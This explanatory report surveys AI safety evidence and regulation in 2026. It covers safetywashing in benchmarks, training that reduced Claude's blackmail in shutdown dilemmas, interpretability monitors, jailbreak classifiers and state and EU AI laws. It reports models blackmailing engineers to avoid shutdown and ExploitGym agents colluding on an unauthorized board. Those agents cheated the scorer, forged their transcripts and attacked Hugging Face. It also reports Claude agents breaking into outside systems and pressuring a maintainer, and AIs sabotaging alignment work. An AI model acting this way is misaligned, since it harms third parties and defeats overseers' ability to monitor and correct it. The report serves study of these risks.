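They started with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary tests of ability in subjects such as math, medicine and logic. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most:

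capability score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₁₂ × score₁₂

This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation across the tests, so it is a reasonable measure of general capability. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The result is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100 percent if one reverses the other.

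| Safety test | What a high score means | Agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model correctly answers questions about long texts. | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral considerations. | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions. | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer. | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups of people alike when making decisions. | 33% |
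| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards. | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion. | −67% |
| Biosecurity questions | It lacks knowledge that would help with biological weapons. | −88% |

The ability tests agreed with one another by an average of 67.5 percent, so the first four safety tests measure much the same thing as an ability test. Ren and colleagues found this overlap in around half of the safety tests they examined. A model can do well on ETHICS by knowing which acts people consider wrong, but that knowledge doesn't determine what the model will do. More capable models did worse on the tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

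Safetywashing doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. Two perfectly calibrated models can get very different scores:

50% sure and right half the time: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

90% sure and right nine times in ten: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

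The second model gets the better score only because it answers more questions correctly. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation.

The models in this study are now very old, and the exact figures have probably changed. A property can also be important despite a high correlation. Truthfulness, for example, matters, but if it improves whenever models do, safety researchers can achieve more by working on something else. A test with a low correlation may still not measure anything useful.

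Researchers can test a safety method by applying it to one copy of a model and comparing that copy with an untreated one, which keeps general ability roughly constant. Comparing different models can't show whether a particular method works. A method deserves some credit if it reduces dangerous behavior relative to the untreated copy, more if the improvement carries over to situations the researchers didn't train for, and the most if it still works on stronger models.

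### Teaching a model why

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's blackmail mainly to a gap in its training. Nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas it had tools and could act on its own.

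Some researchers think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on the text it first learned from, which includes a lot of science fiction about disobedient AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test story had a name other than Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. They measured how often each version blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The amounts of training material are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

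| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Copying good behavior barely helped, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that behavior helped far more.

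In the advice conversations in the last row, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. Training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much of the other material, even though they look much less like the test. The version trained on them also behaved best on a broader automated assessment.

Training a model on a safety test can hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A company that relied on the blackmail test would have missed much of the remaining danger.

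Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training it on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave, and on fiction about admirable AIs. Improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but Anthropic was testing its own models, and those models are old. In a more recent assessment from inside the company, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

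### Reading what a model doesn't write

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies monitor that text for signs of trouble. Monitoring gets harder as models improve, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

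Interpretability researchers try to understand the computation inside a model. A model represents what it is working on as activations, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into text.

The tool uses two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation's numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt numbers as accurate as possible. The process is a little like describing a face to a police artist who has never seen it. If the drawing resembles the face, the description must have contained the important details.

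Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models they studied, even though nothing in this training directly rewards descriptions for being true or even readable. They also found that AI agents given the tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without it.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model had apparently recognized a test without mentioning it. This matters for every other safety result, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

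Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to break a model down into parts that people could understand and to explain how those parts together produce its behavior. In a December update, Lindsey conceded that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic now runs monitors built on such tools. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Smith says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had already turned from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems by December 2025.

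Some interpretability researchers remain as ambitious as before. The company Goodfire argued in 2026 that a model's individual neurons, its smallest computing units, are easier to understand than researchers had assumed. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes Goodfire's evidence. Removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent, and most neurons seemed to have a single role.

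Testingthewaters praises the work but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. Being able to explain a neuron on ordinary text also doesn't mean being able to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried, and safety depends mostly on those situations.

### Misuse and software flaws

Safeguards against deliberate misuse have improved, and outsiders can partly measure the improvement. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. It also pays outsiders who find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past these defenses. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system that would find jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of paid participants combined.

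Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated system with the results of its reward programs related to biological weapons between April and September. The company judged its own success, and finding a vulnerability is easier than fixing it, but a defender who finds vulnerabilities first has a chance to fix them. In the 2024 study, jailbreak resistance did not rise with capability, so this kind of progress is unlikely to be safetywashing.

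The same study found that more capable models contain more information about weapons, so safeguards have to keep improving just to hold the risk steady. Another approach is to control the knowledge a model can use. A study listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a way to confine knowledge with both good and harmful uses to separate modules that a company can switch on for a trusted biologist and off for everyone else.

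AI has also begun to make ordinary software more secure. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists the study as *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Such work used to be slow; for example, experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

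Unlike most safety methods, machine-checked proof should get better as AI does. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a much simpler program checks every step. But the guarantee covers only the property that was proved. One of the new proofs rules out crashes from memory errors in certain test programs, on inputs up to a fixed size. It doesn't protect against stolen passwords, and nobody has a comparable proof that an AI has safe goals.

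### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed test environment, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

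Three investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, says that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked throughout the benchmark. They then worked together for days to try to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with the logs.

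Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in. The blogger Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its system for monitoring written reasoning was not running. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. So the incident is stronger evidence that OpenAI used its safety tools poorly than that the tools don't work.

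It also exposed a weakness in them, because the investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and the agents had researched how to forge or delete such records. METR found small successful forgeries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry adds that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the model's activations, and that METR could not query the main model afterward. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

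Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company used AI agents to search 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case. It later found that case, and found no others in a search of 481 million transcripts.

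In a separate incident in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access for a cybersecurity test. The institute says nobody was harmed.

Anthropic and the institute had both switched off Claude's usual safeguards against hacking. The incidents therefore show how the models behave without those safeguards, not that the safeguards fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, and they were still present in stronger models.

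Testing agents one at a time can also miss dangers that arise when they work together. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, but the message board let them pool their efforts. Researchers have found blind spots in the monitoring systems that companies use to catch misbehaving agents.

### Whether today's tests apply to superintelligence

Even flawless results on current models might provide little evidence about a superintelligence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most models of the time pretty well aligned. He would have found it hard to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human, and would probably have picked Claude. He was still very worried about future models.

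Claude's own history supports his worry. Conversation-based safety training was enough for chatbots, but not once the models began to use tools. Adding tool use is a small change compared with going from today's AI to superintelligence.

The largest change would be in what a model could do without being caught or stopped. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs." He wants to first get AIs to follow instructions in safe situations, but their good behavior then has to carry over to the dangerous ones. Researchers can't test that directly without giving an AI a real opportunity to take over.

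Anthropic's safety case for its current models has a similar limit. Its *Risk Report* (2026) considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed, based partly on the company's experience with earlier models. The report acknowledges that this argument could fail if, for example, abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow, or if models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

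Rare failures are a problem even without sudden changes. If testers run a model n times and see no disaster, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a disaster per run is below about 3/n. After a million clean runs, that limit is about 3 in a million, so a billion uses could still lead to about 3,000 disasters.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, is trying to get around this problem. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how its researchers hope to do so:

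1. Watch the model during training and detect each new structure as it forms.
2. Use that knowledge to improve a mathematical estimate of how the model behaves.
3. Apply the estimate to the situations the model will face, and calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make that chance smaller.

This approach lets researchers estimate the risk of a catastrophe before one has happened, just as an engineer can estimate when a bridge will collapse from the strength of its steel.

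If this method worked, it would be a strong answer to the doubt about testing. But Winer describes only a hope, and the center still lacks the broad estimates it needs. The method also depends on understanding much of how a model works, and the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have become less ambitious about reaching that understanding.

A more modest reply is that each generation of models resembles the last, so researchers can check at every step whether their methods still work. This is a good reason to study the strongest models available. The argument is less reassuring if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that several generations pass before researchers finish testing their methods on the first.

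### The climber and the chalk

Some philosophers raise the possibility that safety research could make the eventual disaster worse. *AI Safety*, a 2025 article by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in *Philosophical Studies*, illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, but it wouldn't prevent the fall. It is kinder to refuse, because a fall from four feet may break a few bones and a fall from much higher could kill her.

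The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious AI failure will happen sooner or later. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting anything that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety work delays the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

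If all four premises are true, people shouldn't do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't lead to more dangerous instruments.

An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety requires precision that destruction doesn't. If safety and danger grew at the same pace, a brief lapse would be enough to cause a disaster, and a later lapse would be worse.

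Another response is to limit the damage after a failure, as a net under a climber would. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this can help. Their example is handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down. But they doubt that anyone could undo the damage from a very powerful AI.

A calculation shows how much depends on the premise that failure is certain. Suppose that without safety work, an early disaster causes damage d. This disaster has probability a of shocking people into abandoning dangerous AI for good. If it doesn't, a far larger disaster follows, with damage D. Safety work prevents the early disaster and has probability s of preventing the larger one too.

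expected damage without safety work: d + (1 − a) × D

expected damage with safety work: (1 − s) × D

If the early disaster kills 10,000 people and the later one kills everyone, d is too small to matter. Safety work is then worthwhile if s is greater than a, meaning that it is more likely to prevent extinction than an early disaster is to make people stop. Cappelen and colleagues assume that safety work is certain to fail, which in effect sets s at zero. If it has even a modest chance of lasting success, whether it is worthwhile depends on how people would react to an early disaster.

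The evidence on that is mixed. Nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. The break-ins of 2026 led to investigations and new safeguards, but AI development continued. The break-ins were far milder than the failures Cappelen and colleagues have in mind, so they don't show how people would react to 10,000 deaths. The calculation also leaves out the chance that people would respond to an early disaster with better safety work, which would strengthen the case against chalk.

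Even if Cappelen and colleagues' argument succeeds, it applies only to some kinds of prevention. A pause keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so it can't make a later failure worse. They themselves mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible policies for people who accept their argument. Software proofs and limits on weapons knowledge do more to reduce the damage from a failure. The argument best fits training that makes an AI agent dependable enough to sell, because customers will give it more power.

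### Turning AI toward safety research

People who hope that safety can keep up often count on AI to do the research, a strategy Carlsmith has called "AI for AI safety." AI already does some of this research. Claude wrote the training material in *Teaching Claude Why*, and the most important step was having it rewrite its answers to fit its constitution. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. AI also found the jailbreaks in Anthropic's October comparison and wrote the proofs for the 123 software libraries. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the report's argument.

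AI helps most when people can easily check its work. They can test whether a jailbreak gets past a classifier, and a computer can verify a proof. It is much harder to tell whether an AI has reported an alignment experiment honestly or searched thoroughly for problems in another model. The agents that overlooked the fourth Claude incident may have made a mistake, but a misaligned AI could ignore one on purpose.

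Anthropic's researchers take seriously the possibility that AIs will deliberately do poor work on alignment. Their blog lists a study of how to guard against this, and case studies of leading models from several developers that sabotaged code and falsified labels used to monitor AI. A company that relies on such models for safety research needs a way to catch sabotage that doesn't depend on the same models.

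AI also speeds up the research that makes models more powerful. If it doubled the pace of both safety and capability research, each new level of capability would arrive in half the time, with no more safety knowledge than before. To make AI safer, companies would have to give safety a larger share of their AI researchers' time, or slow capability research while safety research catches up.

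## Have laws and company commitments made AI safer?

OpenAI had a system that could have caught its agents before they reached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running. Such safeguards protect people only if companies use them. By late 2026, three American states and the European Union had passed laws meant to hold the largest developers to their safety plans. Most of these rules require disclosure. Only the EU can take a dangerous model off the market, and none of the four laws lets a regulator stop a company from building a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous.

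### What the laws require

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
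| Who checks | State emergency office and attorney general | New oversight office and attorney general | Independent auditors, state emergency agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the AI Office can evaluate a model itself |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
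| Power to remove a dangerous model from the market | No | No | No | Yes, within the EU |

The main duties in the state laws apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This computing threshold is 100 times the level at which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban training.

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, which results require safeguards and how it protects its models from theft. The company must also report on each new model by the day it is released. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries matter because an AI can do damage before any customer uses it, as happened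 in the break-ins of 2026.

The laws in all three states define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Human extinction would qualify, but the laws don't treat it differently from an accident that seriously injures 51 people.

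Companies have to report only a narrow set of incidents. A loss of control counts as a critical incident if it injures or kills someone. Otherwise, the main case they must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents forged some of their own records during a test of hacking ability, so the attack on Hugging Face may well qualify. A model that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer probably wouldn't qualify.

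### Which rules could stop a dangerous model

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €900 million.

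The EU's AI Act covers American companies too, because it applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, as the European Commission explains in its answers to developers. But a recall ends sales in Europe without stopping copies that run in an American data center. It also does little about a model that escapes during testing, before the company has offered it to anyone.

The AI Office prefers to start by talking with companies. The European Commission calls technical discussions with them its "first tool of choice," and most of the relevant companies have signed the voluntary code of practice that spells out their duties. The office may also have too few staff to take more forceful action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose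 models by 2030.

In the United States, New York comes closest to having the power to stop AI development. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state unless they register and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. That would stop a company that refused to register, but a company with a dangerous model could still register.

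States can also fine a company for breaking its own framework. If the framework says the company won't release a certain kind of model without a specific safeguard, releasing it anyway is a violation. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise. It may also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

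The fines are too small to change a large company's plans by themselves. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered, and Anthropic raised 27,000 times that amount in its stock market listing. If releasing a model a month early would earn $100 million, a company wouldn't wait even if it knew it would be fined, though bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers might make it wait.

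Illinois adds an outside audit. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and companies must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The company chooses and pays its auditor. The version of the law in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from making payment depend on the findings. The audits compare companies with "their own standards," as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a company that set weak standards and met them would pass.

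Lawmakers considered stronger rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required shutdown mechanisms and extensive testing before launch, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 originally included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul has raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

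The state laws have no federal counterpart, and the federal government may try to overturn them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Illinois passed its law anyway. Its lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reports for Capitol News Illinois. Few companies would give up that much business to avoid publishing a safety framework.

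Disclosure still has some value, though it makes AI safer only if someone acts on it. A regulator that receives regular risk summaries can learn what to ask for in a stricter law, and employees can compare what their company does with what it has published.

### How company frameworks work

Several developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. In a framework, the company names some dangerous abilities, tests each new model for them, and commits to certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

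The approach lets a company move quickly while its models are weak and makes it spend more on safety as the models become dangerous. It depends on tests detecting the danger in time and on the company accepting the results even when doing so is expensive.

In May 2025 a threshold clearly changed what Anthropic did. The company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. So it released the model with misuse classifiers and stronger protection against theft, though it hadn't established that the model had reached the threshold.

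Anthropic's best-known act of restraint came in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that its formal policy didn't require withholding the model. In an outside review, the research group Epoch AI confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but said the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

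About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. So the restriction gave defenders weeks of extra time to repair software. It also shows that a company can choose to hold back a valuable product, but nobody could have forced Anthropic to do so.

In February 2026, two months before that decision, Anthropic weakened its most important promise. Its 2023 policy had committed it not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It replaced this commitment with published risk reports, safety goals and a more conditional promise to delay. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors kept going.

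Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but a company could make it whenever pausing would put it at a disadvantage, so a promise to pause offers little protection if the company can drop it for that reason. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other companies made a simpler commitment, to be open about how they assess their models. Google did not meet it in March 2025, when it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking its word. Google had called the early version experimental and said it was honoring its commitments. SB 53 now requires a report no later than the release, so on this point the law improves on the promise.

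The companies still won't make the most important commitment, which is to hold back any model that fails independent safety tests. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't promise to do this automatically, according to 張子恆 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a Taiwanese news report. A company might reasonably refuse because a badly designed test could block a safe model, but it could address that worry by agreeing on the test and a way to appeal the result.

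### What outside assessors have found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire, and eight independent experts graded eight companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and none of the other five got above a D. No company scored above a D in the area that covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans.

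The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has a reason to want companies to get low marks, though outside experts do the grading. Companies also earn marks for publishing information, so a secretive company might be safer than its grade suggests, and a company with excellent documents might ignore them. The ranking is better evidence about openness and planning than about the chance of a disaster.

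For the second full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, more than 100 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio reviewed the published research without recommending particular policies. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organizations advised them. The experts found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that evidence of how well such measures work in practice was still limited. They also warned that testing before release has become harder because models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

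### What insiders say

Employees can see whether a company follows its own rules, but outsiders can't easily check their accounts. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures."

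The three researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

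OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. Either way, the dismissals could make other employees more hesitant to talk to outside evaluators, who depend on their help.

Whistleblower laws might not protect such conversations. The Illinois law covers disclosures to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. California's law, which was already in force, covers much the same recipients. Neither law lists independent evaluators such as METR.

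David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. One departure can't settle how safe a company is, but Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than an ordinary employee's complaint because transparency laws rely on the kind of report his team wrote.

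On October 8 Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One reason to leave is that respected safety researchers make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit staff and reassure governments even when executives overrule those researchers. People who leave can also speak more freely, as Jacob Coxon did, and work for regulators or independent evaluators that badly need their skills.

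The case for staying at an AI company is that someone will run its safety tests either way, and it should be someone who cares about the result. Outsiders rarely get to study the strongest models before release, and they can't turn on a monitoring system the company has left off. Insiders can also act together, as 1,386 employees did when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They had more influence with the government because they still worked at the companies.

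Whether it is better to stay at an AI company or leave depends on the job. A researcher who can delay a release, or who would notice a violation and report it, gives up real influence by leaving. Someone whose work mainly makes the next product dependable enough to sell gives up much less, and may be adding to the danger by staying. Mass departures could also leave each company with only the people who worry least.

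### The proposal to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike the laws already passed, it would no longer let companies decide whether to build superintelligence.

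The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalize today's AI because it defines the forbidden systems so broadly. A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late if such a system could resist being shut down, so the law has to forbid systems at an earlier stage of development. But the earlier that stage is, the more products the law forbids that are useful and fairly safe. Voters seem torn in the same way in polls about bans.

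Opponents can also point to China. Like a pause by the United States alone, an American ban would need an international agreement to last.

Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI (recursive self-improvement), a priority for the next Congress. This ban comes much closer to the source of the danger and would not restrict medical and office tools. But AI already does a growing share of ordinary research and programming at the leading companies, so the law would have to specify how much human involvement is enough, and inspectors would need access to the companies to enforce it.

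### Rules adopted and risk reduced

Governments have adopted far more rules since 2024, but there is little evidence yet of how much those rules have reduced the risk. This is partly because the laws mostly require what leading companies were already doing. New York's legislators wrote in the act that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards against weapons can't be credited to laws that took effect later. The laws probably do more to hold leading companies to their existing practices and to extend those practices to companies that publish less.

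SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack shows that a company can be subject to a transparency law and still leave an important monitoring system off, though one failure doesn't prove that the law was useless.

Better evidence would include releases that companies delayed because of a failed test, faults that auditors found and companies then fixed, and fewer serious incidents relative to how much AI is used. Little of this is public. The states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

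New York is still building the staff to enforce its law. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois won't require audits until January 2028. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.
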